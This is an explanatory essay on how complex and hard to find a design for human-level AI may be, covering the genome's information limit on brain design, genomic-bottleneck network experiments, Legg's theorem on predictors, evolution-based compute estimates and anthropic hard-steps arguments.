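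He seems right, and his point applies even to their claim that any approximate model of a complex system soon drifts away from the real one. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in London in three months, but it keeps simulating realistic weather. Similarly, a machine could reason competently without having the same thoughts as a given person at the same moment. The prediction about language has also held up poorly. Rapaport noted in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded appropriately in conversation, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

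Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger against the narrower goal of emulating a particular person. If small errors in a brain model do grow quickly, the emulation would soon stop matching what that person would have done, however good the scan. Their mathematics does not settle whether it would still think like that person in a looser sense.

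## How much of the design the genome could hold

Nobody knows the brain's procedures or its full learning rule, but the genome gives an upper limit on how long a description of them could be. Every brain grows from a fertilised egg, whose DNA sequence has a known length. Some people conclude from that length that strong AI needs only a fairly short program.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, so each position carries at most two bits. One set of human DNA has about 3.1 billion positions, or base pairs, which gives

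3.1×10^9 × 2 = 6.2×10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes.

A person inherits two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that storing the differences would take only a few more megabytes. *Lost in translation*, a neuroscience article, compares the total to the contents of an old compact disc.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome's capacity with the size of a list of the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. A list of the targets of 10^14 synapses would therefore take 3.7×10^15 bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome holds. With 10^15 synapses, the ratio would be ten times higher. More efficient addressing would barely help, because even if every neuron connected only to cells among its nearest million, each address would still take about 20 bits.

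The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has more than enough room for a full wiring list. It can hold about 2×10^8 bits, while a table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which needs only 302², or about 91,000 bits. The genome could store that table about 2,000 times over. But the wiring still varies from worm to worm, so having room for a wiring list is no evidence that a genome contains one.

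The human genome has to encode rules for growth and learning instead. Zador's simplest example is a rule that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which can lay out a grid of any size. In real brains, growing axons use molecular labels on the surfaces of neurons to find their targets. *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* describes a simulation in which one precursor cell, with a simulated network of genes, grew into a neural network that could classify patterns and restore damaged ones.

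*Lost in translation* infers from the gap that much of the brain's functional architecture must vary from person to person. The gap alone does not show this, because a short rule can produce the same enormous grid every time. Noise during growth and differences in experience are better reasons to expect variation.

Not all of the 775 megabytes is useful. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, but presumably does not need 40 times as many instructions. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford compared the genomes of several mammals and estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2 per cent of the human sequence. That would be about 64 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain.

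### Kurzweil's tens of megabytes

Kurzweil has argued since at least 2001 that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he estimated the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gave 30 to 100 million. By 2010, according to a press report, his estimate was 50 million, with half of that for the brain. At 25 bytes per line, the brain's half would make a million lines of code.

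Kurzweil said that most of the genome is redundant and that lossless compression would remove the redundancy, but the best programs for compressing DNA still need about 1.6 bits per position, or some 600 megabytes in all. One sequence, called Alu, recurs hundreds of thousands of times, but mutation has made the copies differ, and a lossless method has to store every difference. Reaching 50 megabytes would mean discarding the differences that have no effect, which requires knowing which ones those are. Rands's estimate suggests that Kurzweil's figure is in a reasonable range anyway.

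Assigning half of the genome's information to the brain is harder to defend. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, and most of those are active in other organs too, so there may be no well-defined share to measure. This matters little for an upper limit, since the brain cannot use more genetic information than the whole genome contains.

The biologist PZ Myers rejected the entire approach in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), arguing that genes act only through cells, proteins and development. He described the genome as the data and development as the program. In his account, the genome is a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic that determines when cells use them, and the brain takes shape through interactions between billions of cells. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Its sequence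 takes very little storage, but biologists had to do experiments to find out what it does because its effects depend on other proteins.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He was using the genome to argue that the design is not enormously complex. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later interactions add to it. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor would not reveal how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it.

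### What belongs in the total

Much of this dispute is about the decoder. A compressed film is useless without software to play it, and a fair measure of its description length includes that software. For a newborn's brain, the sum is something like

design ≤ genome + egg cell and womb + laws of physics.

*Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"*, by neuroscientists, reaches Kurzweil's conclusion by citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed that a program cannot produce anything more complex than the program and its data combined. Interactions between cells, however intricate, add no information, because a computer that had the starting state and the laws could in principle reproduce them. Myers's general claim about seeds is therefore wrong for any process that runs without randomness or outside input.

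The laws of physics seem to add little information to what the genome holds. They are the same for every species, and physicists can state them with a few equations and some measured constants. The far decimal places of those constants could in theory contain information that brains need, but the constants have not changed since the first animals with brains appeared. Genomes have changed in that time, and the differences between species' brains follow the differences between their genomes.

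The information in the egg is harder to measure than the information in the genome. The egg supplies working machinery, including the molecules that read DNA, and no one has counted the bits in how this machinery is arranged. Indirect evidence suggests that the egg contributes little to the brain's particular design. When biologists clone an animal by putting the nucleus of one of its cells into the egg of a closely related species, the offspring resembles the species that supplied the nucleus. The method usually fails with distantly related species, so the egg must be compatible with the nucleus.

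Myers is right that randomness and experience add information. An adult's brain contains a language, memories and skills that were never in the DNA. The genome limits only the design of the system that acquires them. Chance also adds neuron-by-neuron detail that takes many bits to describe, but an engineer would need to copy that detail only to reproduce a particular person.

An engineer could leave out a great deal, because a computer does not have to digest food, fight infection or grow from one cell. If RHEB's job is to help produce the right number of cells, a programmer can simply create that number. A programmer who writes the finished circuit's rules directly also does not need to predict how proteins fold or what they do. Myers complained that nobody could predict a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so accurately for many proteins in 2020, but biologists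 still could not read off all of a protein's functions by then, as Myers had forecast.

A program for those rules could also be longer than the genome, because chemistry performs many steps for a cell that a programmer would have to spell out. It is guaranteed only that some program of roughly the genome's length would work if it also simulated the physics of a growing embryo, which would take far too much computation to run. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that following every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s. The shortest program that a real computer could run might be considerably longer than the shortest possible one, and nobody knows by how much.

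Kurzweil was right that the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design, but Myers was right that this brings no one much closer to having the design. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) treats the brain's complexity and the prospects for reverse-engineering it as separate questions, and the two men were often answering different ones. The worm's genome, for example, would fit in 25 megabytes, yet researchers still have no complete working model of the worm.

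### Squeezing networks through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome's size and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful. Much of what animals do needs little or no learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A small genome has to encode the wiring for all this behaviour, which should favour wiring rules that work in many situations over rules that fit only one.

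In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can specify a working network. They used a large artificial network to perform a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a small one to act as the genome. Each unit in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network by going through all the pairs.

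The researchers trained the large network for a short time, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They replaced the large network with the small one's approximation and began again. For the digits, they did this 500 times. They wanted to know how well the large network performed once the small one had generated it, before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
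|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in ten classes | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

An untrained network scores about 10 per cent, the level of chance, on the digits and the photographs. When the team shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digits, the network started at chance, so the placement of the strengths mattered and not just their distribution.

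The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and 1,973 were enough to generate a version that scored 94 per cent. Part of that compression was possible because the original network was larger than it needed to be. A plain linear classifier gets about 92 per cent of the digits right with 7,850 numbers, and Shuvaev and colleagues note that a standard method can delete 90 per cent of a typical network's connections with little loss. The network for photographs also started with a layout that engineers had designed for images, which the small network did not have to encode.

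The results on learning were mixed. A network generated in this way began with a better score but improved no faster than one that started from scratch. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. The method did better with harder images. A genome trained on the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did, although the genome contained 92 times fewer values. The compressed cheetah ran normally, while uncompressed ones often slid on their backs or tumbled on their heads. The compressed cheetah also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

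Later studies extend the idea to recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that such networks matched directly trained ones on two tasks and were far more compressible. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact artificial genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. However, the random sample included only 65 competent networks, and the two groups had different distributions of connection strengths. The study also did not test other compact encodings, so the advantage may not come from growth itself.

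These results make it more believable that a small genome can specify useful behaviour. But the brain would need a ratio of about 600,000, and the tasks are far easier than the ones that define strong AI. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should scale well because labels lengthen only slowly as a network grows. For 10^11 neurons, the labels need only 37 bits. That gives the smallest genome that could tell the neurons apart, but a genome that small might not be able to wire them to do anything difficult.

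### One learning rule or many mechanisms

If tens of megabytes are enough to hold the design, it could be either a short general learning rule with some routine biology around it or thousands of special-purpose mechanisms. At 10,000 bytes each, 2,500 mechanisms would fit in 25 megabytes.

One argument for a short rule is that the cortex looks much the same all over. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of it carries out the same basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in their inputs and outputs. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that they had redirected visual signals to the auditory part of the brain in newborn ferrets. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and the animals could use it to see. People also learn algebra, chess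 and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have supplied a mechanism for each.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has developed this into a theory of the whole brain. He estimates that about 96 per cent of it by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its connections are useless to the animal until experience changes them. Most of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and reactions that steer the learning. On this view, the part that produces general ability could have a short description even if the drives are many and messy, and an engineer could leave most of them out.

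Some prominent programmers expect the code to be short too. John Carmack, who wrote much of the video game *Doom* and later founded an AI company, said in 2022 that AGI would probably take tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, also expects the core program to be small. Both expect far fewer lines than Kurzweil's million. The genome gives no reason to go that low, and their expectations are guesses about how simple the right idea will turn out to be.

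Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that no single principle lay behind intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described it as the work of many simple agents, each good at something different. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten kinds of innate machinery that AI might need, including ways to represent objects, causes, places and paths. He also pointed out that DeepMind had built a method for searching ahead through possible moves into its self-taught game programs, so they had not started from nothing.

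Biological evidence supports this side. People have a patch of cortex devoted to recognising faces, and damage to it can remove that ability while leaving others intact. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. Marcus argued in a 2004 book that the small number of genes is no obstacle, because the body can use the same gene in many different combinations.

Each side can explain the other's best evidence. The ferret experiments show that auditory cortex can learn to process sights, but sights and sounds may need similar processing, and the result doesn't show that this cortex could learn to reason. A general learner might develop a face area through constant practice, starting from a slight inborn preference for faces. Strong AI also doesn't need everything the brain contains. The best-documented inborn behaviours in animals tend to be ones a machine could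 do without, such as the deer mouse's burrowing instinct. Marcus's list is a more serious problem for the short-rule view because representing objects and causes would be useful for nearly any task. Engineers can test whether a general learner can acquire these abilities from data, even before neuroscientists find the brain's own rule.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to expand their theories. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought that software for strong AI required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that the brake would prevent scientists from reaching it as soon as Kurzweil had predicted.

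Allen described the brain's structures as individually shaped by evolution, each for its own purpose. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, that if every circuit were unique, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He concluded that the design must contain massive repetition, which leaves far less to understand.

This counts against the claim that every circuit has its own design, but much less against the brake itself. Thousands of different mechanisms would fit in the genome and could still take a century to work out. Repetition helps only once researchers know what the repeated part does, and after decades of work on the cortex they do not agree on that. Compact instructions may even make the problem harder, since a tightly compressed program is usually harder to read than a long, plain one.

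AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* found too little support in Allen and Greaves's article to evaluate its claims about the pace of research, and called for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. The argument's weakest premise now seems to be that the software has to wait for a scientific understanding of cognition. *The neuroscience of transformers*, a 2026 review, notes that networks of simple units, trained by gradient-based optimisation, now rival or exceed people in some domains. Their builders did not have the theory that Allen and Greaves thought they would need. The brake may well slow neuroscience but have little effect on AI.

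### Why a perfect learner cannot be short

There is also a mathematical argument that very powerful learners have to be complicated. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that see the start of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. He started from Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method from the 1960s that no computer can carry out. A predictor is universal if it eventually makes the correct predictions on every pattern a computer could generate (*Solomonoff induction*, 2026). Legg wanted to know whether a real program could come close to this ideal and still be simple.

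He measured the complexity of a sequence, K, as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. His theorem is that a predictor p able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself satisfy

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

The proof is short. For any predictor, there is a second program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts, so the predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip the answer, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, and a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must be more complex than n. Legg also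 proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough.

The theorem applies to a predictor that never fails on any sequence up to the limit, so it does not imply that strong AI must have a long description because the world is complicated. People do not meet that standard, since a few lines of code can generate an encrypted stream of digits that no one would ever learn to predict. Strong AI has to match people at cognitive tasks, which do not include learning every sequence that a short program could produce.

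A simple predictor can also learn things far more complex than itself. A sequence that endlessly repeats the same million random bits has a complexity of about a million bits. A very short program can still learn it by looking for a repetition and copying what came before, because the million bits come from the data. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 2×10^7 waking seconds, or roughly a year, that adds up to 2×10^14 bits, more than 30,000 times the capacity of the genome. Much of this data is repetitive, but it would be surprising if a learner could not extract more information from it than its genes contained.

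Legg went further and showed that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than roughly 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. For 100 digits, that allows about 10^30 steps, so long predictors are necessary only for sequences that hardly any real process could produce. His short predictor is useless in practice, though, because it tries every program up to a certain length, which could take some 10^60 steps at the hundredth digit. A learner that has to answer in reasonable time may need a longer description, full of shortcuts suited to its environment, and Legg's theorem does not determine how much longer.

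Legg also concluded that once n passes a certain size, which he put at around 1,000 bits for a reasonable choice of mathematical system, no proof can establish that a particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity, even when it does. This does not rule out proofs about more modest abilities. But he expected that the theory would become too complicated to work with even before that point, and that researchers would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

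## What evolution's search says about how hard intelligence is to find

A design can be short and still be very hard to find. The part of the human genome that natural selection preserves would fit in about 64 megabytes, but no search could try every possible file of that size. Evolution still found one that builds a human brain, without any theory of intelligence, because organisms with certain random variations left more offspring than others.

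Moravec argued as early as 1976 that because evolution had produced intelligence, engineers should be confident of doing the same. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

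Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) separates two arguments from evolution. The first is that evolution's success in producing intelligence is a sign that the problem cannot be extremely hard, whatever method engineers use. The second is that engineers could repeat this success by running evolution on a computer.

### From evolution's success to engineers' success

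The argument from problem difficulty has four premises and a conclusion:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, it is not very hard for evolutionary processes to do so.
- If it is not very hard for evolutionary processes, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
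- Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that intelligence evolved, and they grant that engineers will probably solve any problem that is not extremely difficult. The step from what evolution did to what engineers can do needs more support, and evolution can't provide it. In his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people have made supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which evolution never did. People can plan and use theory, so he treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper limit on the difficulty of engineering it. The limit is not strict. Biologists have spent decades trying to make a living cell from simple chemicals, which once happened on Earth without any engineer.

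The remaining premise, that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, is less certain once we consider how evolution produced it. The computer scientist Eric Baum has very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The number of possible DNA sequences as long as the human genome has almost two billion digits. Evolution cannot have found ours by trying sequences blindly, so either a path of small improvements led most of the way or Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

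### Replaying evolution on a computer

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate programs, tests them and copies the best. The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes that intelligence was not very hard to evolve, and that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a practical amount of time, the selection that produced it.

AI researchers could skip much of evolution's work. For instance, computers run on electricity, so nobody would need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies a cell with energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They count neurons instead of animals because testing a candidate usually takes far more computation than producing it, and a test of intelligence would probably involve running the candidate's brain. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many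 neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25.

To replay a billion years in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life did:

FLOP/s = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron.

The last number depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year |
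|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2×10^6 | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. Their upper figure agrees with the table, but their lower one is a thousand times too small for the inputs they state. It implies that each neuron needs only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one arithmetic step every 17 minutes. They may have twice subtracted the saving from modelling neurons in groups.

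The slip affects their conclusion that even a century of progress would not be enough. They compare the range with Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 FLOP/s, and note that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10^15, just about reaching 10^31. The conclusion therefore holds only for the corrected figure, 10^34, which would take about 120 years.

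Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020 as the most conservative part of a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review her inputs and the criticisms of them. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a small worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and that they had existed for about 10^16 seconds:

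10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Retellings of these estimates give different exponents partly because Cotra's figure is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's are rates for a computer that runs for a year. A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, so their corrected range is a total of 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of that range, partly by coincidence. If each of her worms has about 300 neurons, she counts about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom do but gives each one about 30 times as much computation as their least demanding model does, so the two differences cancel.

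### Why nobody can say how much a cleverer search would save

An engineer would not have to search as wastefully as evolution did. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and it often works against it, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Selection also acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defenses against parasites that keep evolving. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a mediocre design that a person would notice and bypass.

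Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all they know. Saving 5 orders of magnitude from the corrected range would mean the replay needs between 10^29 and 10^39 FLOP/s. Saving 25 would mean it needs between 10^9 and 10^19, and a cheap phone can do 10^9. To narrow this down, we would need to know how much of evolution's work contributed to intelligence and how directly a better search could reach it. Anyone who knew that would already know a good deal about how hard intelligence is to find, which is what the estimate was meant to measure.

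Artificial networks show that particular abilities can be learned with far less computation than evolution used. At Cotra's rate, the world's animals perform as much computation in a millionth of a second as ResNet-152 needed to learn to classify photographs. The comparison favours ResNet, which had labelled photographs and human designers who were themselves a product of evolution. But an engineer trying to build strong AI would also have human data and designers.

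The calculation also leaves out the environment in which animals evolved. Cotra's method assumes that simulating neurons would be enough, an assumption Sempere (2022) rejects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Evolution took place in a physical environment that already existed, but a programmer would have to simulate one. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Sempere's figures for this extra computation are too small to change the total of 10^41, but another critic's proposal to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule raises it to 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on these numbers and gave up, because nobody knows how coarse a simulated environment could be and still produce intelligence.

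Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. Rewarding abstract reasoning directly seems more efficient than waiting for it to help an animal find food. They still conclude that gains from clever search are unlikely to make the evolutionary-algorithms argument work, which leaves the looser argument from problem difficulty. Both arguments depend on the premise that intelligence was not very hard to evolve.

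### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

Suppose that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. If the universe is large enough, intelligence will still evolve somewhere. The beings on that planet will find that evolution produced them, just as they would if intelligence appeared on most planets with life. We therefore cannot tell from our own existence whether intelligence evolves often or almost never. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

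Shulman's slides illustrate this with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, bats and dolphins would probably not have it, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it is not extremely hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because any observers who evolved on a planet would find intelligent life there, however hard it was to evolve.

The effect could also make the compute estimates too low. If Earth was one lucky planet among many, 10^41 FLOP covers only the search that succeeded. In the forum discussion *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil considers multiplying the figure by the number of planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence, which could be unlimited in an infinite universe. Another participant replies that running one search for longer is usually much better than starting many separate ones, and Erdil works out how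 much difference this could make.

Erdil's model assumes that intelligence requires N improbable steps in sequence. The chance of completing them all in a time T is then roughly proportional to T^N, as long as that chance is small. If the chance on a single planet is 10^-20, the search has to run about 10^(20/N) times longer to have a good chance of success. That is only 100 times longer with ten steps, but 10^20 times longer with one, which is equivalent to trying 10^20 planets. The correction can be modest, but only if the odds for each planet are no worse than about 10^-20, a number Erdil took from a speculative model of how far apart alien civilisations are. At odds of 10^-1000, the search would have to run 10^100 times longer even with ten steps.

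### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about what a person may infer from the fact of existing. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Suppose you are one of these people, you know how the game works, and you see that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

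Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all people or all intelligent beings. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, while if it landed tails, your chance was only 10 in 1,000. So the odds are

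1 : 0.01, or 100 to 1 for heads,

and the probability of heads is 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you know your room number, tails is 100 times more likely than heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

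Someone applying this to evolution might start out undecided between a universe in which most living planets produce intelligence and one in which only one in 10^1000 does. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the person should stay undecided, because in both universes every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the first universe becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the second, because it contains 10^1000 times as many beings in our position. Even biological evidence that favoured the second universe by a trillion trillion to one would then make no practical difference.

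Humans appeared late in Earth's history and nobody has seen any sign of aliens, which complicates the result for SIA. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would have evolved late in their planet's history and seen no sign of aliens. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be somewhat hard to evolve, but not so hard that most of the universe's resources for supporting observers go unused.

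SIA would rescue the evolutionary argument with almost no evidence from biology, which seems a good reason to be wary of it. It also requires anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like themselves to become certain that they live in one. And it can turn a small suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty. Some philosophers accept these results. SSA's answers can change with the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. But under SSA, evidence from the history of life can still matter.

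### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find anything similar in other animals. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, therefore provides evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve that is largely free of this bias.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without having been trained to. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years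 ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. If complex learning and memory had required extraordinary luck to evolve after that wormlike ancestor, they would probably not have appeared in so many branches.

Shulman sees three ways to read this. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have nervous systems. A very improbable step may separate crows and octopuses from people. Or the luck may have come earlier, if the early nervous system that all these animals inherited happened to have a design that evolution could keep extending.

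The evidence is not enough to choose between them. A shared inheritance can hide how hard a trait was to evolve. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and their growth depends on some of the same genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Intelligence in different animals could also depend on something equally obscure that they all inherited. Crows, elephants and humans all owe something to the extinction of the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, so if that event opened the way for bigger brains, all three benefited from the same luck. An octopus may solve problems in a way that would never extend to algebra, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and do nothing else.

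No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This may be because the last step was very hard, or only because the first species to take it tends to close the niche to others. Convergent evolution makes it less likely that the steps from the first nervous systems to the cleverest nonhuman animals were extremely hard, but it provides no such evidence about the origin of neurons or the step from those animals to humans.

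### Hard steps and the lock-picker

The timing of events on Earth might help with those gaps. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half of the sun's main lifetime to appear. The typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Earth was far younger. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear fairly late.

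He proposed that evolution had to pass through a small number of hard steps, each of which would take longer, on average, than the planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson used an example to explain what such steps would look like in hindsight. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open.

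In one successful run, the times from shortest to longest were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks, but nobody could tell which of the others belongs to the 100-hour lock. Replacing that lock with one that takes a million years on average would hardly change the times in successful runs. The new lock would also open in 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because runs in which it took too long are excluded.

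The time left at the end is more informative. When n hard steps all happen within a habitable period of length T, they fall at more or less random points in it and divide it into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. The final interval, between the last step and the end of the period, should therefore average

T / (n + 1).

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and 1.1 billion remain, n + 1 is about 5, so the best guess is four hard steps. The chance that a successful planet completes all n steps by time t is (t/T)^n, where T is the total habitable time. With seven steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is (4.4/5.5)^7, or about 21 per cent, which agrees with Hanson's calculation. Hundreds of hard steps would be incompatible with so much time left.

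Carter first allowed one or two hard steps because he thought that life on Earth could last as long as the sun. Later climate models cut the estimate of the remaining time to roughly a billion years, and he raised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Other researchers have found that as many as 12 steps would still fit at the usual 95 per cent level. These estimates don't constrain how hard each step was.

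Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) also tried to estimate the difficulty in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They took the steps to be the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and used the date of each to estimate its usual waiting time. Their prior spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so a waiting time of one to ten million years started out as likely as one of one to ten billion. They then corrected for the fact that we could observe only a planet on which all four steps happened in time. The expected waiting times came out longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

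The model also shows why the second half of that result is weaker than the first. As a step's average waiting time grows towards infinity, the probability of seeing Earth's dates, given that all the steps happened, levels off instead of falling to zero, so the dates cannot be used to distinguish a step that takes 100 billion years on average from one that takes 10^100. The posterior probability of extreme waiting times therefore depends largely on the prior's upper limit, which the team admits is hard to choose without controversy.

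One justification given for very long waits is the example of a protein with 300 building blocks and more than 10^285 possible shapes. A blind search would never find the right shape, but most modern proteins fold within seconds because every move towards it lowers their energy. The example supports both sides, since it shows that a search can be hopeless without a slope like this to follow and easy with one. The two sides disagree about whether there was such a slope towards intelligence.

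### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question Carter's starting point in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Most of the model's supporters have been astrophysicists, economists and futurists, while Mills's group approaches it from the history of the Earth. They propose that humans appeared late because early Earth was unsuitable for them, and possibly also for complex cells and animals. On their account, each became possible only when conditions such as oxygen levels had changed enough. These changes took geological time, so the delay does not require any step to have been improbable.

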